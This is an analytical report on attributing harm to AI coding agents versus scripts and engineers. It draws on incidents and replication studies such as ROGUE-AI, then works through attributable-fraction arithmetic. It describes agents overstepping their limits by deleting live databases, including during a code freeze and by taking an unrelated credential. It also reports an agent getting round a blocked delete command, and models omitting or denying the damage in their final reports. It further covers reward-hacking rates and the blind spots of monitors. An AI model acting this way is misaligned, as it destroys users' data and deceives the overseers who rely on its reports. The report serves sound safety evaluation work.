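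In 2012, Knight's new software reused the signal that had once switched on the old function. A technician failed to install the new version on one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading began, the signal made that server run the old function, which kept placing orders because its counter no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight's staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made them run the old function too. The losses brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, and the SEC fined it $12 million (*Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, Los Angeles Times, 2013).

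*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes an incident in which a Google engineer tried to send one rack of machines to have their disks erased. A faulty query instead selected every machine in the company's content delivery network, which stores copies of material close to users. Cleaning up by hand took two days.

People contributed to these failures, for example by leaving a field blank or missing a server, but the software turned small slips into large losses. A person told to delete a pension fund's live servers would probably have asked why, but Google's system deleted them automatically when a set date passed.

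Like the GitLab and S3 outages, these cases show the size of a failure but not its frequency. Size matters when comparing programs with agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a script and an agent each delete a million old volumes in a year. The script fails once, deleting 500 live volumes before anyone stops it, while the agent makes 50 separate errors that each delete one live volume. The agent has 50 times as many incidents, but the script does ten times as much harm, so an analyst who counted only incidents would recommend the wrong one. The agent's losses could also come in large batches if many copies of it made the same error at once.

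### What Terraform did and what the agent decided

The deletion of Alexey Grigorev's website and database in February 2026 shows how to separate a tool's behaviour from an agent's decision. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses. He described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata.

He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records the infrastructure it manages in a *state file*, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything listed there.

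Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the setup that ran the course platform. The agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also forgotten that the state file, Terraform's list of what it had already built, was still on his old laptop. Without that file on the new laptop, Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

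While the agent was removing the duplicates one by one, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the temporary state file with the old one, which listed the live system. It then ran "terraform destroy", saying this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually. Terraform deleted the servers, the network and the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's automatic backups of the database were deleted too.

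Terraform worked as designed, and would have deleted the same things for an engineer or a script using the same state file. The agent had chosen to put the old state file in the working folder and to delete everything on the list at once. Either choice alone might have been harmless. If the temporary state file had stayed in place, "terraform destroy" should have removed only the duplicates. The old state file would have done no damage if the agent had kept deleting duplicates individually.

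Fortune called the setup mistake on the new laptop the root cause. The mistake did start the sequence, but the missing state file alone could not have led Terraform to delete the live system, because without that file Terraform had no record of the system. The deletion became possible only when the agent restored the old state file.

Grigorev also had a chance to stop it. In his first account, the agent announces the command and he lets it continue because it sounds logical. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the agent suggests the command and he agrees, unaware that the state file has changed. In both versions, he saw the command but not the list it would act on. By default, Terraform lists what it is about to delete and waits for someone to type "yes", but his timeline also mentions "auto-approve", an option that skips the confirmation.

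How much harm the agent added therefore depends on which software it is compared with. A script that deleted only resources created after 10 p.m. that evening would have left the live system alone, so compared with that script, the agent added the whole loss. The loss turned out to be about 24 hours without the platform, because Amazon found a hidden copy of the database and restored it. Terraform, given the same command and the same list, would have done the same damage, so compared with Terraform, the agent added no harm.

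A routine that Grigorev built after the deletion could serve as the existing automated system in this comparison. Every night it creates a copy of the database from a backup, checks that the copy works, and deletes the previous night's copy, so it deletes hundreds of databases a year in the account that holds the live one. It would destroy live data only if its rule picked the wrong database. A count of its safe deletions would help estimate how often such rules fail.

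Grigorev accepted responsibility for the loss, but told Rootly that working by hand, he would not have unpacked the live state file and then run the command, because he knew what it would do. This supports attributing some of the harm to the agent, although he said it with hindsight. The agent's choices may also have been unusual. Wang and colleagues recreated a "terraform destroy" incident with an old state file and ran two models on it for 12 sessions in total, none of which ended in harm. With so few sessions, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 24%.

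### Whether any script could have done it

After the PocketOS deletion, some programmers blamed whoever had made it possible to delete a live database with one command, rather than the agent, because they thought a person or a faulty script would have sent that command eventually. Steve Jones, a database administrator, argued similarly in Voice of the DBA's *Limit the Blast Radius* that people had left a flaw in the system's design and that the agent made a type of mistake people also make. He considered agents "faster" than humans, but not necessarily smarter or better.

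The argument is right about the function. A confirmation step or a delay before deletion protects the data from every caller, and often neither exists. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They estimate that 90% of the tools that can do serious damage, such as deleting data or moving money, have no confirmation step of their own. The application that runs the agent can ask for confirmation instead, but 16 of the 25 they examined did not do so by default.

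A bad call that is rare in any one task becomes likely over enough tasks. If the chance of a bad call is p in each task, the chance of at least one in N independent tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1 in 10,000, a company that performs 10,000 tasks a year has a 63% chance of a bad call within one year and a 99% chance within five, so it should expect to lose data if it leaves such a function unprotected.

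But, like Amazon's remark that the mistake behind the Cost Explorer interruption "could occur" with any tool, the argument leaves out how likely each caller is to make the call. The figures below are invented, for a company that does 10,000 tasks a year:

| Caller | Chance of a bad call per task | Expected deletions a year | Average time between deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script with no delete command | 0 | 0 | Never happens |
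| A script that deletes volumes on a list | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Engineers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 year |
| An agent | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | About 5 weeks |

The function is the same in every row. The claim that "someone would have done it eventually" is true of the last three rows and false for the first script. Where it is true, "eventually" means ten years for one caller and five weeks for another.

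Blaming only the agent would be just as wrong. On these figures, a confirmation step that stopped 90% of bad calls would prevent nine of the agent's ten deletions a year, as many as the company would prevent by going back to engineers. But the agent would still cause ten times as many deletions as engineers working with the same step, so the company would have good reason even then to ask whether it should use the agent.

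Before testing a model on a rebuilt incident, Wang and colleagues run two scripts through the incident. A reckless script must cause the harm, and a careful one must avoid it. The reckless script shows that the harm is possible, and the claim that "any script could have done it" establishes only that. Neither script shows how often a model will cause the harm. The five models that Wang and colleagues tested caused it in between 18% and 33% of sessions. Yao and colleagues also gave small models the same delete tool and an injected instruction to misuse it, and found that the models called it at very different rates.

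"Any script" also covers many programs that nobody would write. The agent at PocketOS took a token from a file unrelated to its task. A script would do this only if its author had programmed it to search other files for credentials. Few companies would have used such a script, so it is not a realistic baseline.

Fixing the function may also work less well against an agent. A script cannot find another way to delete data when a command is blocked. Grigorev told Rootly he had seen a Twitter post in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex was blocked from running a delete command and wrote a small program that deleted the files anyway. The story is second-hand, but it explains why he now thinks an agent should have no access to live data.

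An agent can also be less likely than conventional software to make a bad call. Claude Code warned Grigorev against combining his two projects, whereas an ordinary script would have done so only if somebody had foreseen the problem. An agent running Amazon's clean-up might have noticed that the old plan was in use.

### Tasks that no script can do

Companies often use agents because no program with fixed rules can do the whole job. The software baseline for the whole job is then undefined rather than zero, because a program that cannot do a task has no harm rate for it. An analyst can either report that the baseline is undefined and use a human or no-action baseline instead, or compare the agent with software only on the part of the job that a program can do.

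Most programs rely on packages written by other people. When a new release of a package appears, bots such as Dependabot and Renovate propose changing the version number. Sometimes the new release breaks the program's own code, and somebody has to repair it. *Update from Hell* (2026) tests coding agents on 203 updates of this kind from real projects. The agents often repaired some of the affected files but missed others, an error the bots avoid only because they do not attempt the repair.

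Suppose a company handles 1,000 updates a year. In 800 of them changing the version number is enough, and in 200 the code also needs repair. These invented figures show how many updates break the company's live service:

| Work | Agent | Company's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 800 simple updates | 8 | 4, with a bot |
| 200 updates with repairs | 10 | 12, with engineers |
| All 1,000 | 18 | 16 |

The agent caused 18 failures and the bot caused 4, but 10 of the agent's failures came from repairs, which the bot never did. On the simple updates alone, the agent caused 4 more failures than the bot. The repairs have no software baseline, but the agent caused 2 fewer failures on them than engineers did. Without the agent, the company would use the bot for the simple updates and engineers for the repairs, and the agent caused 2 more failures overall than that combination. The best option would be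 to keep the bot for the simple updates and use the agent for the repairs, with an expected 14 failures.

Somebody must also want the narrower task done. A mail filter can delete every newsletter older than a year, but Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails she didn't need. If the filter deletes nothing important, that is evidence only that deleting old newsletters is safe.

A task may also seem beyond a script only because nobody has tried hard enough to write one. The laboratory website in Schulz and colleagues' experiment labelled its scans so inconsistently that choosing the right ones seemed to require judgement. The developers then found that the site could show a report's text beside the list, and a script could check that text for fixed phrases. Schulz and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a language model writes a data-collection program once, and the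 program then runs without the model. A company could compare its agent with a script written this way, which an engineer can read and test before it runs on live data.

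## Re-running the incident with one thing changed

Someone has to recreate the incident many times, with one thing changed, to find out what would have happened if the live data had been out of reach or if an engineer had been doing the work. The largest such attempt for agent incidents is ROGUE-AI, a system Wang and colleagues built to test news reports and companies' accounts of what happened. It keeps the agent the same and changes the environment.

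### The Replit deletion as an experiment

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while working for SaaStr, a company that runs events for software businesses. The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system, and the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent then misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The reports blamed the fact that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

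Wang and colleagues treat such a report as a causal claim that an agent with this task, in this environment, destroys data more often when the hazard is present than when it is absent. To test the claim, they built two copies of the environment. In both, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search in a demo application, under standing instructions that declare a code freeze. In the incident copy, the test suite rebuilds a table in the live database each time it starts, which wipes 1,206 records. In the matched control, the tests build their tables in a temporary database, so they do no damage. The agent has the same reason to run the tests in both copies.

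The effect is the difference between two harm rates for the same model:

hazard's effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

Across all the rebuilt incidents, GPT-5.6-luna's harm rate was 17.9% with the hazard and 0.2% (1 of 549 sessions) without it, so the hazard raised the rate by about 18 percentage points.

The subtraction is only as good as the two copies. Wang and colleagues set five conditions:

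| Condition | In the Replit rebuild | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is possible with the hazard | Running the tests wipes the live table | Every model looks safe |
| Harm is impossible without it | The tests use a temporary database | Some of the harm has another cause |
| The copies differ only in the hazard | The task and tools are the same | A second difference could explain the result |
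| Ordinary work leads to the hazard | Programmers run tests to check a repair | The agent needs a push that the report does not mention |
| Every element comes from the report or its sources | The code freeze is in the report | The experiment tests a different incident |

The first three conditions make the difference in harm rates a fair estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuilt environment. The other two determine whether the estimate applies to the original incident. When a report omits a detail, such as the agent's standing instructions, the builders use a neutral default and may not add any pressure or hint of their own.

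The Replit rebuild does not fully meet the last condition. Wang and colleagues describe the original task as one that seemed to need a change to the database. In their version, the agent is repairing a search and runs the tests only to check its work. The rebuild seems to reproduce the shared database more closely than the request.

Wang and colleagues use Fisher's exact test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven if the hazard made no difference. If 7 of 15 incident sessions and none of 15 control sessions ended in harm, which is close to the Replit result, the probability is about 0.3%. A result has to fall below 5% to count. Each model ran only three times in each condition, and even 3 harmful sessions out of 3 against 0 out of 3 gives exactly 5%, so pooling the five models makes it much easier to reach a clear result. The researchers also correct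 for running many tests, since about one in 20 would otherwise pass by luck even if no hazard had any effect.

### What the models did

The project began with 253 reported incidents. Wang and colleagues compared each record with the most detailed source they could find and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model name. Two more conflicted with their sources. They rejected one of these, the deleted season of The Challenge Sverige, because the broadcaster's investigation had blamed a person. "Unresolved" would have been a safer label, since the broadcaster had an interest in that finding and published no log.

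The researchers built 108 replications of 96 qualifying incidents. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions that contained a hazard and in at most 1% of the control sessions. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In most of those 62, the agent was doing its job and missed something ordinary, such as the fact that a database was shared.

Wang and colleagues also say that they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of their 108 replications, but the five current models caused it in only 57 (53%). In later attempts, older or weaker models caused the harm in another 23, and the other 16 needed a revised environment, such as one that allowed the agent more turns. So most of the reported incidents can be reproduced with some model, but current models repeat only about half of them.

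Results for a single incident are also less reliable than the averages. As a check, a different AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall rates of harm were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old. But the two versions matched on whether the incident recurred in only 6 of the 11 cases. An estimate of an agent's share of a particular loss should therefore draw on more than one rebuild of the incident.

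The matched controls show that the hazard matters, but not why the agent ran into it. To find out whether the agents simply lacked a fact, Wang and colleagues supplied it. In the replications that each model had repeated most often, they attached a note to everything the agent's tools returned:

| Note | Sessions that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| A neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98%, depending on the model |
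| The hazard, without its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| The hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, then, would have avoided nearly all the harm in these sessions if the consequence had been spelled out. Other models often went ahead despite the warning. Wang and colleagues found the same split when they repeated the first harmful step of each of the 208 harmful sessions, changing one thing at a time. In 42 sessions, the model still caused harm whichever change they made, even a warning immediately before the step. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of those 42.

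The human baseline depends on whether the agent knew that the tests would delete the live data. An engineer who didn't know might well have run them too, but it is harder to imagine a competent person reading that fact and running them anyway.

After each session, software checked the files and records for harm, since the agent's own report could not be relied on. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied it. The same was true of GPT-5.6-luna in 18 of 49. Some of these messages may have been honest, because an agent that had not detected that the tests wiped a table could not report it. Either way, the user learns of the loss later, which can make it worse. No comparable count exists for engineers, who presumably also fail to report some of the damage they do.

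### Changing the actor instead of the hazard

ROGUE-AI has the same agent in both copies, so it measures how much harm the hazard adds. It cannot measure how much the agent adds. That takes the opposite experiment, which keeps the live database connected to the tests and gives the task to someone or something else:

agent's effect = agent's harm rate with the hazard − baseline's harm rate with the hazard

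If every harmful session does the same damage, this is the agent's excess harm expressed as a rate. The two effects can differ widely, as these invented harm rates for the Replit task show:

| Who repairs the search | Tests use the live database | Tests use a temporary database |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | 50% | 0% |
| Engineers who read the documentation first | 5% | 0% |
| Engineers who run the tests out of habit | 45% | 0% |

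Wang and colleagues' design fills in the first row, and the hazard's effect on the agent is 50 points. The agent's effect comes from reading down the first column of figures. It is 45 points against the careful engineers and 5 points against the habitual ones. A company could read the same finding, that the shared database caused the deletion, as clearing its agent. But the finding holds equally well in both cases, and in the first of them replacing the agent would have prevented 90% of the harm. (Shares of this kind overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%.)

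The greatest difficulty in running this experiment with engineers is that they remember earlier sessions. A model starts each session afresh, so GPT-5.6-luna could attempt the Replit task 60 more times after the main runs. An engineer who has wiped a live table once will look for the shared database next time, so each engineer can face a given hazard only once. An experimenter needs about 200 sessions per actor to have an 80% chance of telling a harm rate of 20% from one of 10%, and therefore about 200 engineers for a single incident. If each engineer spent half an hour on it at $60 an hour, the total would be $6,000, whereas Wang and colleagues paid 54 cents to run GPT-5.6-luna through all their replications.

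The experimenter also has to decide how to handle questions from the agent or the engineers. When Wang and colleagues gave the Replit task to two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, both asked for permission because of the code freeze, and neither wiped the table. Many engineers would ask too. Whether the table gets wiped then depends on who answers and how much that person knows, so the same person or script needs to answer both the agent and the engineers.

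Volunteers may also be a poor substitute for a company's own staff. A dangerous test suite can survive for years only if the staff avoid running it, perhaps because someone warned them. Volunteer engineers who have never seen the system might wipe the table more often than the staff would, which would make the agent look better than it should.

A script could not take the agent's place in this incident, because no program with fixed rules could repair an unfamiliar bug. But many companies do have a program that runs the tests automatically after every change. In the incident copy, that program would wipe the table every time, so on the invented figures the agent's effect compared with it is minus 50 points. This is only weak evidence in the agent's favour, because such a program would have exposed the hazard the first time it ran. For tasks that a script can do, such as moving files, a fairer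 baseline would come from asking 20 programmers each to write a script from the task description alone. The harm rate would be the share of those scripts that destroy something.

Wang and colleagues run careful and reckless scripts through each rebuilt incident. This in a sense already changes the actor, but the scripts' harm rates are 0% and 100% by construction. GPT-5.6-luna's harm rate is therefore 18 points higher than that of the careful scripts and 82 points lower than that of the reckless ones, but neither difference compares it with a program that a company would have used.

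### Why the Kiro deletion did not recur

We learn nothing from changing the actor if no actor causes harm in the reconstruction, as happened with the alleged deletion by Amazon's agent Kiro. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times each on a reconstruction of the incident, both in their own setup and in the commercial coding agents, and neither model deleted the environment. A second version, set in a simulated cloud service, also produced no deletion, even with older and weaker models.

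Three harmless sessions are very little evidence. When no session ends in harm, the upper end of the 95% interval that Wang and colleagues use (the Wilson interval) has a simple form, where n is the number of sessions:

highest plausible harm rate = 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

For 3 sessions this gives 56%, so a model that deletes the environment half the time could still pass. GPT-5.6-luna's 30 further sessions, also harmless, lower its limit to 11%. A serious problem could still go undetected. An agent that deleted the environment once in 100 sessions would get through 30 without harm 74% of the time, but over 1,000 maintenance tasks it would delete ten live environments on average.

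These limits also apply only to the rebuilt environment. The published accounts of the Kiro interruption describe the deletion but little of what came before it, such as what Kiro's tools had returned before it chose to start from scratch. A few failed repairs, or an error message that made the environment look like a broken test copy, might have made deletion seem reasonable. Wang and colleagues had to guess this context, and they were not testing Kiro itself.

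Of the replications that failed at first, 11 needed a product feature that the report had left out. Once the builders added it, 8 of the 11 produced the reported harm.

The failure to reproduce the deletion therefore does little to settle the dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times. One would expect the same result whether Kiro never deleted the environment or deleted it because of something in the session that nobody outside Amazon has seen.

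### Restarting from the moment before the harm

If Amazon had saved the state of Kiro's session just before the deletion, investigators could restart it from there instead of guessing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose this kind of test, an executed counterfactual, as a general standard in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of an earlier event in its session should restore a saved state, change only the record of that event, and let the agent continue. More commonly, a person or a model reads the finished transcript and judges what would have happened otherwise.

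Pakhomov and Nijkamp use 24,000 recorded agent sessions, many of which contained a planted attack, to show how transcripts can mislead. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they analysed, the attack had reached the agent through the response of an online service. The designers of the test had put the attack there in 84.6% of the tasks, so the high share may reflect only how they built the test, rather than any special danger in such responses.

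Restoring the saved files may not be enough to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, using a program with fixed rules in place of a model. They then compared each restored copy with the original run. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 copies diverged from the original, and at 20%, 20 did. The saved files were identical in every case, but the snapshots lacked the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments. Once they saved that position too, all 24 copies matched.

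Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each snapshot five times, and the five copies always agreed with one another, even when all of them differed from the original. The usual check compares the copies only with one another, so it would have missed these differences, and an investigator who relied on it could wrongly conclude that a snapshot is faithful.

None of these differences changed whether the task succeeded, because the program retried a failed tool until it worked. This is less reassuring for agent incidents, since retrying does not restore a deleted database. The experiment also did not involve a model, so it does not show whether such differences would change an agent's decisions.

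Commercial models add their own randomness. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a model run by an outside provider, none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. A single restart of a commercial agent is therefore weak evidence, whether or not the harm recurs. An investigator needs many restarts with and without the change to compare the two harm rates.

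Removing an earlier event from the rerun is harder when the event also changed the environment. Before Claude Code deleted Alexey Grigorev's website, it had restored to the working folder an old state file that listed the live servers. If an investigator erases that step from the agent's history but leaves the file in place, the agent faces a file it has no record of restoring, which never happened in the original incident. To measure the full effect of restoring the file, the investigator would have to restart from before that step or change both the history and the folder.

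A saved state would also make it possible to change the actor partway through a session. An engineer could take over from the agent at PocketOS just after the login problem appeared, with the same files and the same record of earlier work. Even with the random numbers saved, the engineer's situation would soon differ from the agent's, because the next random failure would hit whatever command each was running. This comparison too would need many engineers and many runs.

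### How much the choice of model matters

The easiest substitute for a model is another model, and ROGUE-AI makes this change on a large scale. The differences between models look small. Wang and colleagues report that they account for 2% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between replications account for 75%. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, and none did in 51.

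But the 2% covers only differences between the models' averages. Suppose one model always causes harm in the first of two incidents and never in the second, while another does the reverse. Their averages are the same, so the choice of model explains none of the variance, even though it determines whether harm occurs in each incident. Some of the 23% that neither figure covers may come from cases like this, and some is chance.

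The Replit task is probably an example. About half of the sessions with the hazard ended in harm, but GPT-5.6-luna caused none in 66 attempts, GPT-5.6-sol caused none in 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm once in 3, so most of the deletions must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A company using either of those two models on such a system could have avoided most of the expected harm by switching to GPT-5.6-luna.

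Another set of tests found much larger differences between models' averages. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which Gray Swan (2026) defines as exploiting weaknesses in an objective or its scoring without completing the intended task. In the tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest of these rates is nearly 80 times the lowest, whereas in ROGUE-AI the highest average is less than twice the lowest.

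The choice of models is part of the explanation. Gray Swan tested 20, from the newest commercial releases to models that anyone can download, while Wang and colleagues' main runs covered only five. A wider selection will usually show a wider range of results. Cheating rates can also fall quickly between versions. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of its Gray Swan runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, although the interval for the newer model runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

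The more interesting explanation is that the two projects mostly measure different failures. An agent that cheats takes a shortcut it was not supposed to take, whereas most of the agents in ROGUE-AI were doing what the task required and did not recognise the danger. Wang and colleagues' own results point the same way when they are divided by the type of failure:

| Model | Acting on the wrong target (10 replications) | Breaking an explicit rule (8 replications) | All types (108 replications) |
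|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 21% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 17% | 0% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21% | 30% | 33% |

The models pick the wrong database, path or amount at almost the same rate, but they differ in how often they break a rule. The evidence on rules is thin, since each of those figures comes from only about two dozen sessions, and the two rates of zero are compatible with true rates of up to about 14%. Still, it is plausible that developers have found it easier to train a model to respect a stated limit than to notice a danger nobody has mentioned.

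The boundary between the two kinds of failure is unclear. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan counts that as cheating, but Wang and colleagues might have classed it as a wrong target.

Where the scenarios come from also affects the results. Wang and colleagues chose incidents that had already happened, including many that no current model repeats and some that every model repeats. Both kinds raise the share of variance that comes from the replications and lower the share that comes from the models. Gray Swan writes its own scenarios and keeps them private, so outsiders cannot check how much its choice of scenarios widens the gap. It funds these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

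The detection method could add to the differences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to check each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. If one model explains its shortcuts in its reasoning and another doesn't mention them, the first may appear to cheat more. ROGUE-AI avoids this by checking the final state of the environment, but that works only for harm that leaves a trace.

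At least one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, went through both sets of tests, and it did comparatively well on both. Gray Swan reports a cheating rate for it between 0.7% and 9.5%. In the 63 replications that Wang and colleagues could run with it, it still caused harm in 12% of the sessions where an ordinary task led to a hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. For a company choosing between models, a low cheating rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will cause harm during ordinary tasks, for example by wiping a live database when it runs the tests.

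## Calculating how much of the harm is due to the agent

Excess harm is an amount, such as two deleted databases or $200,000. Dividing it by the agent's expected harm turns it into a share, the *attributable fraction*:

attributable fraction = (agent's expected harm − baseline's expected harm) ÷ agent's expected harm

The measure comes from epidemiology. *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution* traces the underlying idea to Levin, who proposed it in 1953 for studies of cancer. An epidemiologist might use it to estimate how much of the lung cancer among smokers would not have occurred if they had never smoked. The obvious baseline for a smoker is never having smoked, but an agent can be compared with several baselines, and each gives a different fraction of harm due to the agent.

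The numbers in this example are invented. An agent makes 10,000 changes to a company's live systems in a year, and 6 of them are harmful deletions. Every deletion does the same damage.

| Baseline | Harmful deletions per 10,000 changes | Agent's excess | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| A script | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| No action | 0 | 6 | 100% |

The company would have expected a third fewer deletions if engineers had made the same changes, and 83% fewer if the script had. The 100% in the last row leaves out the harm of not making the changes.

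Schulz and colleagues' experiment is a real example, although it counted wrong decisions rather than harm. The agent made 16 wrong decisions and the script made 5, so the fraction due to the agent was (16 − 5) / 16, or 69%.

Anyone who publishes the fraction should also publish the excess, because the fraction does not show how much harm there is. If an agent deletes 0.6 databases per 10,000 changes and engineers delete 0.4, the fraction is also 33%, but the excess is a tenth as large. When the baseline is very safe, the fraction also rises little as the agent gets worse. If the agent in the table doubled its deletions to 12, its excess over the script would rise from 5 to 11, but the fraction only from 83% to 92%.

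The fraction is negative when the baseline harm is greater than the agent's. If the agent caused 6 deletions and engineers would have caused 9, the fraction is (6 − 9) ÷ 6, or −50%. This means that the engineers would have done 50% more harm than the agent, but a negative number can't be read as a share of the harm. Dividing by the engineers' harm instead is clearer, because it shows that using the agent prevented 3 of 9 deletions, or 33%.

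Negative attributable fractions can be very large, and a single event can change them greatly, as driverless cars show. Waymo reports 357 fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 435 crashes for the human drivers and 78 for Waymo, so the attributable fraction is about −460%. Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, and the human drivers would have had about 58, so the fraction for these crashes is about −1,830%. One more such crash by Waymo would have changed that fraction to −1,350%, but would have changed the reduction only from 95% to 93%.

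### Splitting the excess into volume and error rate

Companies often adopt agents to get more work done. Suppose the engineers would have made only 2,000 changes in the year the agent made 10,000. At 4 deletions per 10,000 changes, their expected harm is 0.8 deletions. The agent's is still 6, so its excess is 5.2 deletions and the attributable fraction is 87%.

Both 33% and 87% are correct. A company deciding who should make a fixed number of changes needs the 33% figure, while a customer who wants to know how much more often the company will delete data needs the 87% figure. The extra 8,000 changes presumably also did some good, and the company should count that before blaming the agent for the deletions they caused.

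Part of the excess of 5.2 deletions comes from the agent making more changes and part from its higher error rate. To separate them, an analyst can start with the engineers' figures and replace them one at a time with the agent's. Replacing the volume first adds 3.2 deletions, from 8,000 extra changes at the engineers' rate. Raising the rate on all 10,000 changes then adds 2.0. Replacing the rate first adds 0.4, because the higher rate applies to only 2,000 changes, and the extra volume then adds 4.8.

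| Order of replacement | Due to volume | Due to error rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, then error rate | 3.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Error rate, then volume | 4.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Average of the two orders | 4.0 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

The error rate therefore accounts for 38% of the excess if it is changed last and 8% if it is changed first. The two results differ by 1.6 deletions, the result of applying the extra 2 deletions per 10,000 changes to the extra 8,000 changes. These deletions require both the higher volume and the higher rate, but the calculation assigns all of them to whichever factor is changed last. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) describes the same problem in economics, where studies of how marriage patterns affect income inequality have used methods that assign the whole joint effect to one factor.

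Averaging the two orders splits the joint effect equally between volume and rate. *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, gives a shortcut. The volume effect is the difference in volume times the average rate, or 8,000 × 5 ÷ 10,000 = 4.0. The rate effect is the difference in rates times the average volume, or 2 ÷ 10,000 × 6,000 = 1.2.

The order sometimes hardly matters. The American birth rate fell by 3.536 births per 1,000 people between 1940 and 1988. Das Gupta attributes part of the fall to changes in the population's age and sex structure and part to changes in the birth rates within each group. The joint effect of the two was only 0.024, less than 1% of the total. In the agent example, the joint effect is 31% of the total because the volume grew fivefold.

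The manual repeats Kitagawa's 1955 argument that average values are a logical choice of weights because rates and composition both change throughout the period and their changes usually affect each other. This argument fits a population that changes over decades better than a company that hands its work to an agent in a single day. For the company, the average is a fair convention for dividing the joint effect, but it does not measure anything that happened.

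The average is also a poor guide to what the company should do next, because neither available step would prevent that number of deletions. Limiting the agent to 2,000 changes would prevent 4.8 deletions, and lowering its error rate to the engineers' level would prevent 2.0. To choose between them, the company should use these figures, which show the effect of changing one factor while the other stays at the agent's level.

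### Adding the cost of each deletion

Deletions by agents and engineers may also differ in the damage they do. An agent might delete more before anyone can stop it, or leave the deletion out of its final message, so the company finds out later. Suppose a deletion costs $50,000 on average when the agent makes it and $20,000 when an engineer does, and the agent and the engineers each make 10,000 changes. The agent's expected harm is 6 × $50,000, or $300,000, and the engineers' is 4 × $20,000, or $80,000. Including these costs raises the attributable fraction from 33% to 73%.

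The average of the two orders attributes $70,000 of the $220,000 excess to the higher number of deletions and $150,000 to the higher cost per deletion. A company that counted only deletions would miss the larger part, and might spend money on preventing errors when faster recovery would save more.

If the engineers would also have made only 2,000 changes, their expected harm falls to $16,000 and the excess rises to $284,000. Volume, error rate and cost can now change in six different orders. The same difficulty arises in forecasts of loan losses, where the loans, the economic scenario and the model may all change between forecasts. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) recommends averaging each factor's effect over every possible order when there are few enough factors. This average is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of how partners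 should divide their joint earnings.

| Factor | Effect if it changes first | Effect if it changes last | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (2,000 to 10,000 changes) | $64,000 | $240,000 | $144,000 |
| Error rate (4 to 6 per 10,000) | $8,000 | $100,000 | $46,000 |
| Cost per deletion ($20,000 to $50,000) | $24,000 | $180,000 | $94,000 |
| Sum | $96,000 | $520,000 | $284,000 |

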